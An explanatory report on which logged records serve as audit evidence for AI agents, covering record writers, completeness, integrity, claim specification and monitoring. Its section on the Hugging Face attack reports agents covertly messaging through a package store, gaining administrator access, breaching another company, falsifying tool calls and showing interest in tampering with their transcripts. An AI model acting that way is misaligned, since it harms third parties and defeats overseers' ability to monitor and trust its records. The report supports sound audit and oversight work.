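# Audit evidence for autonomous systems: which logged records support a decision, and which to review and keep

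## What does an autonomous system record, and when does a record count as evidence?

Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion about what an organisation, or a machine it runs, has done. For an autonomous system, meaning one that acts without a person choosing each step, most of that information is in logs, the files in which software records events as they happen. This report is mainly about AI agents. An agent combines a large language model, which generates text, with ordinary software that carries out actions based on some of that text, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying an invoice.

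Evidence is usually needed after someone complains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Somebody has to establish what the agent did, whether company policy allowed it and who is responsible. The paper defines a system as auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to answer these questions, and argues that most deployed agent systems fall short. It is a position paper, supported in part by a count of 617 security findings across six open-source projects. Those findings show weak security foundations more directly than they show missing evidence.

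### One run, eleven entries

In an invented example, a shop uses a support agent to handle refund requests, and a customer asks for her money back. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, then makes a model call, which means it sends the model a text containing her message, the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The standing instructions are called the prompt, and the shop numbers each revision of them.

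The model can only return text, so it cannot open the shop's order database itself. When the text is a tool request, such as the name of a lookup function and an order number, the harness makes the call, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns something that ends the loop, in this case a refusal. The harness passes the refusal to the message gateway, the component that sends messages to customers. The refusal is the run's action, meaning the point where the run changes something outside itself.

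Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, model software of this sort as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, where a checkpoint is a place at which the run stops until a person gives permission or clarification. The shop has put no checkpoint in front of refusals. The run leaves eleven entries:

| No. | Entry | What it holds | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
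| 1 | Request | The customer's message asking for a refund | Harness |
| 2 | Prompt version | Which edition of the standing instructions was in force | Harness |
| 3 | Order lookup | The parcel reached the customer 41 days ago | Harness, copying the order system's reply |
| 4 | Policy retrieved | Refund policy, version 7: a 30-day limit | Harness, copying the policy store's reply |
| 5 | Shipping check | The shipment's status, with no fault on file | Harness, copying the shipping system's reply |
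| 6 | Customer history | Past orders, with the delivery date from entry 3 again | Harness, copying the customer database's reply |
| 7 | Failed call and retry | A tool call that timed out, and the second attempt that worked | Harness |
| 8 | Stated reason | The model's text: the order is past the 30-day limit | Model, with the harness saving the text |
| 9 | Refusal | The decision and the message to the customer | Harness |
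| 10 | Gateway's delivery record | The refusal message reached the customer's mailbox | Gateway |
| 11 | Token and timing figures | How much text the model processed, and how long each step took | Harness |

(The parcel's delivery in entries 3 and 6 has nothing to do with the message's delivery in entry 10.)

### Who writes what

Ten of the eleven entries pass through the harness, the code that calls tools for the model. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of what readers can learn from such records, points out that the harness also writes the account of the run and that no second party confirms it. Even the order lookup is the harness's copy of what the order system returned, so if a bug cuts replies short, the log contains the shortened version.

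The harness can confirm that the model produced the stated reason in entry 8, but not that this reason drove the refusal. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, treats a stated rationale as one more output of the model rather than an observation of the computation behind the answer. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory that its explanation doesn't mention. So entry 8 is weak evidence of why the model refused.

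When a run stops for a person's approval, some component keeps an approval log of who agreed to what, and when. This log can change how an auditor interprets the other records. In the email case, Nian and colleagues suppose that the agent first tried to send a different message, a policy check blocked it, the agent tried again with altered wording, and a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the database query and the sent email cannot tell whether the email went out without incident or was reworded to get around a block.

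The remaining records come from systems on the receiving end. A gateway can log outgoing traffic, and a payment processor or a recipient's mail server keeps its own records. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design includes such a layer, called an "agent mesh", which mediates policy-relevant interactions and produces audit events. How independent these records are depends on who runs the system that produces them. A gateway run by the harness's administrators is not a separate party, even though it is separate software. A *second writer* is a component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events, so entry 10 counts as a second writer's record only if the shop cannot edit it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires an auditor to name the writer of each record because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

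### From telemetry to evidence

Telemetry is everything a running system emits about itself, useful or not. It includes the eleven entries as well as the shop servers' memory readings and health checks. A record is a single entry, and a log is a collection of records. A trace is the set of records from one run, linked and in time order, so the eleven entries make one trace.

A record is evidence when it supports or contradicts a finding, which is a stated conclusion such as "the shop's policy allowed this refusal". IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence (ISA 500), defines audit evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion. The definition covers information that contradicts the managers' account as well as information that supports it. It can also cover the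 absence of information, as when managers refuse an auditor's request to confirm something in writing.

A proposed revision would go further and count information as audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter. Under that wording, a log that nobody has examined would not be audit evidence, however good its contents. The wording may still change, because IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the international board behind the draft, invites comments until December 15, 2026.

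In the refund example, the order lookup and the policy text support the finding that policy allowed the refusal, because 41 days is more than the 30 the policy allows. The token count is irrelevant to that finding, and so is the failed call unless the retry returned stale or partial data. If the customer complains that nobody answered her, the gateway's delivery record is relevant and the policy text is not. If the finance department wants to know how much computing time a refusal uses, the token and timing figures are the place to start. Which entries matter depends on the question, so anyone who sorts a log into important and unimportant records has a question in mind, whether or not they have written it down.

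A record can influence a decision without supporting it, or support it without influencing it, as Wang and colleagues explain in some detail. For example, the model may have taken the delivery date from the customer history and not used the order lookup. This hardly matters for the finding that policy allowed the refusal, since the date supports that finding wherever the model found it. It matters a great deal for a finding about *why* the model refused, which the trace alone cannot establish. The policy retrieval came before the refusal, but that does not show that the refusal depended on it. Checking this would require running the case again without the policy or tracking the flow of information through the run.

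The links between records therefore differ in strength. The harness can log directly that a given call produced a given result, but it cannot log the link from policy to refusal this way. A reader may infer that link afterwards, or the model may declare it in its stated reason. Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest. Their survey is curated and had no independent second coder, but this part is a set of definitions and does not depend on how completely they covered the literature.

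### Older versions of the problem

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before developers of software agents did. A flight data recorder stores selected measurements and a cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech, because investigators ask for these after an accident. Many cars carry a smaller device that keeps data from the few seconds around a crash, also chosen with a later investigation in mind.

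For software that makes decisions about people, *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed recording the whole pipeline around a decision: its inputs, what kind of decision it was, and its effects. The paper was concerned with systems built from other systems, where one organisation's output is another's input and neither can see the data beyond the boundary between them. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) also includes surrounding context, such as system configurations and the state of a workflow. In the refund case, the prompt version and the words "version 7" record this context. Without them, an auditor six months later might check the refusal against a policy that did not exist when the refusal was made.

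Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, considered people's decisions as well as data. They drew on English administrative law, under which a court reviewing a public body's decision also looks at the process leading up to it and the consequences. They use *reviewability* to mean keeping targeted records at each stage, from commissioning and testing a system to individual decisions and later investigations, so that somebody can review both the decision and the process. The refund trace seems incomplete by this standard, because none of its eleven entries records the shop's choice of a 30-day limit or the decision to let an agent refuse a customer without human review.

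The same paper warns against recording everything. Too much information, or the wrong kind, can leave a reviewer as uninformed as secrecy does, and indiscriminate recording raises privacy and surveillance concerns. But incomplete records may show a problem and point to the wrong cause. Lawmakers have since begun to require by law that AI systems keep logs, though this requirement does not by itself settle which records will answer which question.

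### The auditor's vocabulary

Financial auditors have words for the different ways a record can let them down, and the words carry over to agents fairly well.

Occurrence and completeness come from ISA 315, the international standard on assessing the risk of misstatement. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reproduces its wording. *Occurrence* means that the events in the record happened and concern the organisation in question. *Completeness* means that every event that belongs in the record is there. The shop's log fails on occurrence if it shows a refusal the agent never issued, and on completeness if it lacks a refusal the agent did issue.

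Checking whether records are correct and checking whether any are missing require different tests. IAASA gives the example of the money a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated its debts can start by checking the recorded ones. If she suspects understatement, she has to start from other sources, such as later payments, unpaid invoices or the suppliers' own statements, because a missing debt is not in the records. Similarly, someone who reads every entry in an agent's harness log won't find an email that the harness failed to log, but might find it by checking the gateway's list of sent messages against the log.

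A single record can also be incomplete. Nian and colleagues describe a hypothetical log that shows an agent queried a database but includes neither the query nor the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. They also show formally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant record, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, no matter how many other events it contains. For example, a reviewer can still check the 30-day rule if the delivery date is missing from the order lookup but appears in the customer history. If no entry contains the date, the log is equally consistent with a refusal that followed the rule and one that broke it. A trace with no approval entry is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the action or the approval wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may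 be necessary to distinguish these cases, but they leave the measurement problem open.

*Integrity* is the property that a record has not changed since its writer made it. Nian and colleagues grade the protection on a scale from zero to three:

- At level 0, anyone with access can alter entries without leaving a sign.
- At level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them.
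- At level 2 each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and linked to its neighbours, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- At level 3 digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

Few existing systems are described as protecting their records from tampering. In one survey, only two approaches offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed.

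Integrity is the property of a record that people most often overestimate. As *Hearsay* points out, a seal shows that a record is unchanged, not that it is true. Nor does a seal show that the record is complete. If a harness omits an email from its log and then seals the log, the seal does not reveal the omission. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) credits Zhao and colleagues with showing that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing was left out.

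ISA 500 requires audit evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. *Sufficiency* is the quantity of evidence, and the amount an auditor needs rises with the risk of error and falls as the quality of the evidence improves. *Appropriateness* is the quality of evidence, meaning its relevance to the finding and its reliability. The standard gives rules of thumb for reliability, all of which have exceptions. Evidence from independent sources outside the organisation is generally more reliable than internal evidence, direct observation is more reliable than inference, and originals are more reliable than copies. Asking people questions is ordinarily not enough on its own to show that no material misstatement exists. A model's stated reason is the closest thing an agent has to an interview answer, and a careful auditor would give it similar weight.

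The analogy is weaker when an agent's action involves no outside party. A company's suppliers keep their own records of what it owes them, but a policy lookup inside the shop has no such counterparty. For much of what an agent does, there may be no outside record to ask for unless somebody arranged one in advance. An independent source also doesn't help if it has no knowledge of the matter, an exception the standard itself makes. For example, the gateway's records can confirm that the refusal arrived, but not whether it was right.

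Under the standard, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. In the refund trace, the delivery date appears in both the order lookup and the customer history. If the shop fills both from the same order database, a wrong date there would appear in both entries, so an auditor could not use one to confirm the other.

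## Why do most agent logs go unread, and what does that cost?

The refund trace is a short log, and a person could read its eleven entries in about two minutes. If the shop's agent handled 1,000 requests a day, reading each day's traces would take 33 hours, or full-time work for four or five people. The shop would probably not hire them, since nearly all the traces would show an ordinary refund or an ordinary refusal.

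### How much there is to read

Agents that write software produce much longer logs. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, measured 3,973 logs from two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each running four models on the same programming tasks. The logs averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters.

At 250 words a minute and six characters a word, one such log would take about 34 hours to read. A team whose agents attempt 100 tasks a day would produce about 3,400 hours of reading daily, enough for more than 400 full-time readers. This estimate is rough, because an experienced reader skims file listings and test output but takes longer to read code than prose. Even if the true figure were a tenth of this, the team would need more than 40 people to keep up.

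Jyu and colleagues built a tool that condenses each log into a graph. Each node is an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and arrows show the order of the actions. The tool merges repeated actions into one node and colours each node by phase, for example finding the bug or checking the fix. The average graph has about 35 nodes.

| Harness | Model | Average lines per log | Average nodes per graph |
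|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2,004 | 59.9 |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3 | 5,219 | 26.0 |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-R1 | 3,681 | 19.5 |
| OpenHands | Devstral | 12,446 | 72.5 |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 144,587 | 46.5 |
| SWE-agent | DeepSeek-V3 | 15,895 | 15.0 |
| SWE-agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 7,466 | 12.6 |
| SWE-agent | Devstral | 92,314 | 23.5 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent's logs had 72 times as many lines as OpenHands' logs, although SWE-agent's graphs had fewer nodes. Some of that gap may come from where each format breaks its lines. Still, log length seems to depend heavily on what the harness records, and is a poor measure of how much the agent did.

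Most of the drop from 35,664 lines to 35 nodes comes from hiding the text inside the nodes, at about a thousand lines per node. Merging repeated actions shrinks the graphs by only about 15% on average. The graph gives a reader the outline of a run quickly, but anyone who wants to know what the agent saw before it acted still has to open the nodes and read the text.

### Who reads the logs now

Agent logs contain too much for anyone to read it all. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a long task can generate more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. People also learn little from the parts they do read, partly because developers mostly keep logs for debugging. They open a log when something has broken and close it when they have found the fault. The same article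 observes that developers rarely turn what they check during debugging into automated tests that run again later. A developer who notices that an agent skipped a required step may therefore have nothing in place to catch the same omission the next time.

A log that suits a developer may not suit anyone else. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that developers need the detailed sequence of steps and errors, while auditors need permissions, policy versions and retained decisions. A customer disputing a refusal may need only the action that affected her, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the decision corrected. Even a complete technical trace is of little use to her if she cannot see it.

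It is also often unclear whose job it is to read the logs. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only 6 made clear where someone could stop the agent, and only 4 whether the check on its work was independent. The documents explained how a system records its actions much more often than who would act on the record. The sample favours documents with a lot of technical detail, and the counts cover only what developers and researchers publish, so some systems may have controls that nobody has described.

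Companies that build the most capable models have partly solved the staffing problem by having other models read the logs. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how a model reads transcripts of a company's own agents after they have acted and flags suspicious activity for people to examine.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. In a reply under OpenAI's post on the subject, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone apparently speaking for the company wrote that several different monitors check every run.

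A model may read close to 100% of these runs, while fewer than one in 10,000 reach a person through an alert. Whether that is too few depends on what the monitor misses, which is hard to find out. OpenAI reported that its monitor had caught every interaction that employees separately raised as a concern. This is reassuring about problems that employees notice, but the comparison can't reveal problems that both employees and the monitor overlooked. The figures also cover only internal coding agents.

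### What people miss when they read

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with such tools. The agent displays its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots of the browser.

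The researchers first watched people use this display as it was, with three tasks running at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants and agent together got this wrong in ten of twelve completed attempts. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another task, collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, went wrong in five of ten attempts.

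The easiest task, putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, failed only once in nine attempts. In that attempt, the participant had added two side dishes to the order. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error because the log was wrong, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

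People also differed in how they decided what to check. Many focused on the final answer, and some opened the trace only if that answer looked unlikely. This is sensible when time is short, but it misses wrong answers that look plausible. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One participant saw that the agent was getting prices from an unofficial website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

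The researchers then tried three shorter, handmade presentations: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive, and the participants' explanations are more informative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price at one step, and a summary of the plan will not include the misreading.

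In the last study, the researchers attached the checklist to the full trace, linked each requirement to its evidence, and compared this version with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

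Participants' confidence changed more than their accuracy. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Those who caught an error did so in 230 seconds rather than 271. With so few participants, these estimates are imprecise, and the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. But a company that judged the new display by its reviewers' confidence would have thought it worked much better than it did.

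Jyu and colleagues got a far more encouraging result with their graphs. They asked five people to find logs with particular features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. Participants had ten minutes for each set of five questions. They answered 2 of 25 questions correctly with a plain text viewer and 21 of 25 with the graphs. Everyone used the text viewer first, so practice may account for some of the gain, and the researchers acknowledge that the questions suited a visual search.

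A diagram of steps was therefore very helpful in one study and the weakest format in the other, probably because the participants had different tasks. Those with the graphs had an exact pattern to look for, and a diagram makes a repeated command easy to spot. Those with the flowchart had to decide whether an answer was right, and a tidy diagram can make a wrong answer look well founded. A reader with no specific question is worse off than either group, because she can scroll through a log for an hour, find nothing strange and still not know what she has ruled out.

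### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. The company had meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but many began leaving messages in Artifactory, an internal store from which they could install software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

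OpenAI had records of similar behaviour weeks earlier, and in several cases people had looked at them. OpenAI gives the sequence in its own technical report of August 2026:

| Date | What the records showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual network activity, which came from an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
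| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and contained an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control | Responders took it offline, revoked credentials and added restrictions; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity connected with Artifactory | Responders investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice several warning signs and act on them. The failure to act seems more serious. By 27 June, responders already knew that agents were using the package store to communicate. They considered whether they had to stop one evaluation and decided that they did not. On 5 July they treated the compromised store as a security fault and repaired it, which was a reasonable but incomplete response. OpenAI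 writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet recognise that a message board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

Somebody had read the relevant record and described it accurately, but the description didn't reach anyone whose job was to ask what agents might do next if they could talk to each other, so more reading alone would not have fixed this. OpenAI seems to see it similarly, since its planned changes include a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, clearer rules on which teams take part, and an advance decision about who may pause a run.

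Unread logs also contributed. OpenAI had models that monitored its agents' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on internal coding rather than on research work such as ExploitGym, so it learned of the attack late. The agents started a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. The agents' messages about the attack were still in OpenAI's package store at the time.

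OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the breach.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which it expanded after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and messages. However, a security tool had also raised an alert on 27 June, and the run continued. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the agents.

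### Reading the records afterwards

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done. They made three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked mainly from the messages and files on the main board, which the agents had split into about 1.2 million entries, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents with their reasoning.

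OpenAI selected the transcripts for all three visits. For the first two, it searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts. This method works well for reconstructing an attack but poorly for counting the agents that declined to join, because they would leave few such signs. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the message board's location and supplied 1,196, which let the investigators also look at agents that used the board for other purposes. METR estimates that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly took part.

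The investigators also used the auditor's test for completeness to check whether transcripts were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that it could see a little over 90% of the agents' board activity.

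Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. Many were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, and three-quarters of a word per token, one person would need about 36 working years to read 1,300 of them at the reading speed assumed earlier. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect that others remain.

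The records themselves caused some of the difficulty. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The order of steps is usually enough for a developer looking into one failed run, but not for someone trying to establish which of 1,200 agents did something first.

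Other results depended on how the investigators framed the question. When they estimated how many agents had shown an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, a strict definition gave at least 20%, while earlier, looser definitions gave about 50%. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, easily recognised tests among these calls, but could not rule out subtler cases.

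METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but cannot rule this out because agents had gained administrator access to the system by 19 July. It also found that some agents had exchanged files through other services, which the copy did not include.

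The investigators produced a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigation was still narrow. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

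The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or how effective its safeguards were. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and they were not tasked with checking its claims. Most of what is publicly known about who saw the warnings in May, June and early July, and what they did next, therefore comes from OpenAI.

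## What has to be settled before anyone can say which records matter?

Which entries in the refund trace matter depends on what the auditor wants to find out, and "Was everything in order?" is too vague to help.

Lawyers and financial auditors have long judged the relevance of evidence by what it is being used to prove. A note on the American rules of evidence, printed in the U.S. Code (2011), describes relevance as a relation between an item of evidence and something a party wants to prove, rather than a property of the item itself. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American audit regulator's standard on evidence, similarly ties relevance to the assertion an auditor is testing. It adds that relevance depends on how detailed the information is, when the auditor runs the test, and whether she is looking for overstatement or understatement.

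The level of detail matters even in the refund example. The order lookup helps show that policy allowed one refusal, but it barely supports the claim that the shop never refused a customer still within 30 days. For that claim, an auditor would need the delivery date behind every refusal and some reason to think her list of refusals was complete.

### Turning a statement into a claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that a question is not specific enough either. In its example, a firm has an agent that summarises documents from a folder and emails them to people, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". By the paper's definition, an auditor can check such a claim only if someone has specified four things before anyone gives a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching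 a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records by then.

The paper rewrites the firm's statement as a claim about March 2026:

| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment that goes outside the firm needs a grant, meaning a permission from the authorisation server that names the recipient and the file. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email |
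| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorisation server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway that every external email must pass |
| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that every email complied; anything else is undecidable |

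The new claim is narrower than the old statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Either change might surprise a client who read the original statement. An operator could exploit the rewriting by choosing a claim so narrow that it is almost certain to be true, so an auditor should report what was left out along with the verdict.

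A claim such as "our agent is safe" doesn't meet the definition, regardless of what the logs contain, because nobody has said what would count as unsafe. The definition is adapted from ordinary assurance work, in which an accountant checks somebody else's statement. IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* ordinarily requires her to decline the job unless the criteria are suitable and she expects to be able to get the evidence.

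Other claims about the same agent require different records. To check that the agent in use is the one the firm documented, an auditor would compare the versions of the model, tools and approval controls in the run's records with the versions in force, and would have little need for the emails themselves.

If the firm says that an evaluation shows its agent can spot excessive permissions, the March logs don't help at all. The auditor needs to know which version the firm evaluated and how it did on each source of test data compared with a trivial method, because a buyer can learn very little from an overall score alone. The paper illustrates this with its own benchmark, where one set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, and a method that flagged everything scored 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 between sources.

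### Why one exception is enough

The March claim is *contradicted* when the records show that at least one email within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* when the records cover every such email and show that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record she would have needed.

Suppose the agent sent 200 emails with attachments in March. If one went out without a grant, the claim that every email had one is false, whatever the auditor learns about the other 199. But if she finds valid grants for 199, the claim is still unsettled, because the last email might not have one. She also starts out knowing only how many emails she has records of, not how many were sent. To support the claim, she therefore needs some evidence that every email was recorded, which a log written only by the audited party cannot provide.

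Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, gives a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

Coverage is M/N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number of those with a validated record. If the gateway delivered 200 emails and the agent's log contains 190 of them, the log's coverage is 0.95. If the auditor instead takes N from the agent's log, she gets 190/190, or 1, and misses the ten unlogged emails. N therefore has to come from a source other than the agent's log, such as a workflow specification or a rule about what passes through the gateway. Even a coverage of 1 doesn't prove completeness, since an email that bypassed the gateway would be missing from both N and M.

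An auditor sometimes needs a complete log to contradict a claim, too. To show that nobody gave a grant, she needs a grant log with nothing missing for the period in which someone could have given it. This is still much less than she needs to support the claim, because she has to do it for only one email.

Under this rule, one unapproved email produces the same verdict as 100, although a client would care about the difference. Financial auditors deal with this through materiality, a judgement about how large an error must be before it matters. The paper leaves out both materiality and sampling. A firm that wants to know how well its approvals work should ask for a count of violations as well as a verdict.

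Undecidable verdicts were already a problem in hospital audits, where logs often lacked the information to show whether a disclosure of patient data broke the rules. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) therefore modelled logs in which each fact is true, false or unknown.

An undecidable claim should not count as a pass just because nobody has found anything wrong. *Operational Identity* (2026) gives an indeterminate result the same standing as no examination. It does so for a different kind of audit, which tests whether a system's way of deciding that two things are the same matches its declared rule. The paper notes that privacy, trade-secret and access restrictions often lead to indeterminate results. If auditors reported these together with passes, a company that kept auditors out could look as good as one that let them in and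 passed.

### Five states of evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* follows the March claim through five states of evidence, using records invented for teaching.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves just one outside lawyer. The firm may want to fix this, but the auditor can't decide the March claim because a configuration does not record what the agent sent. The auditor could have decided it with both the delivery log and the grant log.

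In state B, she has entries from all three writers about email tx-19. The agent's log refers to a grant. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that a person had approved this grant for the email's recipient and file. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway recorded its delivery a second later. The gateway also computed the attachment's hash, which matches the one in the grant.

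So tx-19 complied with P-7. The policy requires prior approval, and the server's entry in the grant log shows it. The gateway's hash is also necessary because it shows that the file the person approved was the file that left the firm. The auditor can't settle the March claim as a whole until they have matched every other delivery to a grant.

State C concerns tx-23, which went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under a user's account, but names no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the server's log contains no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, tx-23 broke the policy and contradicts the March claim.

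The grant log is decisive again, this time because it has no relevant entry. The agent's log also helps, because it shows that the agent sent the email. The chat confirmation doesn't count under P-7. If the policy accepted such confirmations, this one would be the central record, and the auditor would have to decide whether to trust an approval recorded by the agent's own software.

The confirmation also means that the user may well have seen the email and agreed to it. The firm's original statement, that a person approves every external email, would then be true of tx-23. The verdict contradicts only the rewritten claim, which requires a particular kind of approval, so a newspaper that reported "firm's agent sent email without human approval" would be going beyond the evidence.

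In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks a correlation identifier, the reference that links entries about the same email across logs. The firm lost that hour of the server's grant log when it moved its data to new storage. The verdict for this email is undecidable without those entries.

In both tx-23 and tx-31, an auditor sees an email with no grant. A complete log shows that nobody gave a grant for tx-23, but the log that might have contained one for tx-31 no longer exists, so it would be wrong to report tx-31 as a violation. A firm that loses its logs will then get undecidable verdicts where a more careful firm would get violations, and without some penalty for lost logs, the method would reward bad record-keeping. The paper recommends reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the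 needed information.

In State E, the agent log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. The gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the log contains only three. The server has no grant matching the fourth.

The verdict here is undecidable, although the case looks at least as bad as tx-23. The March claim covers only emails the agent sent, and a person may have sent this one from the same account. Alternatively, the agent may have sent it by a route its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. In either of those cases, the missing grant contradicts the claim, again assuming the grant log is complete. A field in the gateway's record that identified the sending program would probably settle whether the agent sent the email.

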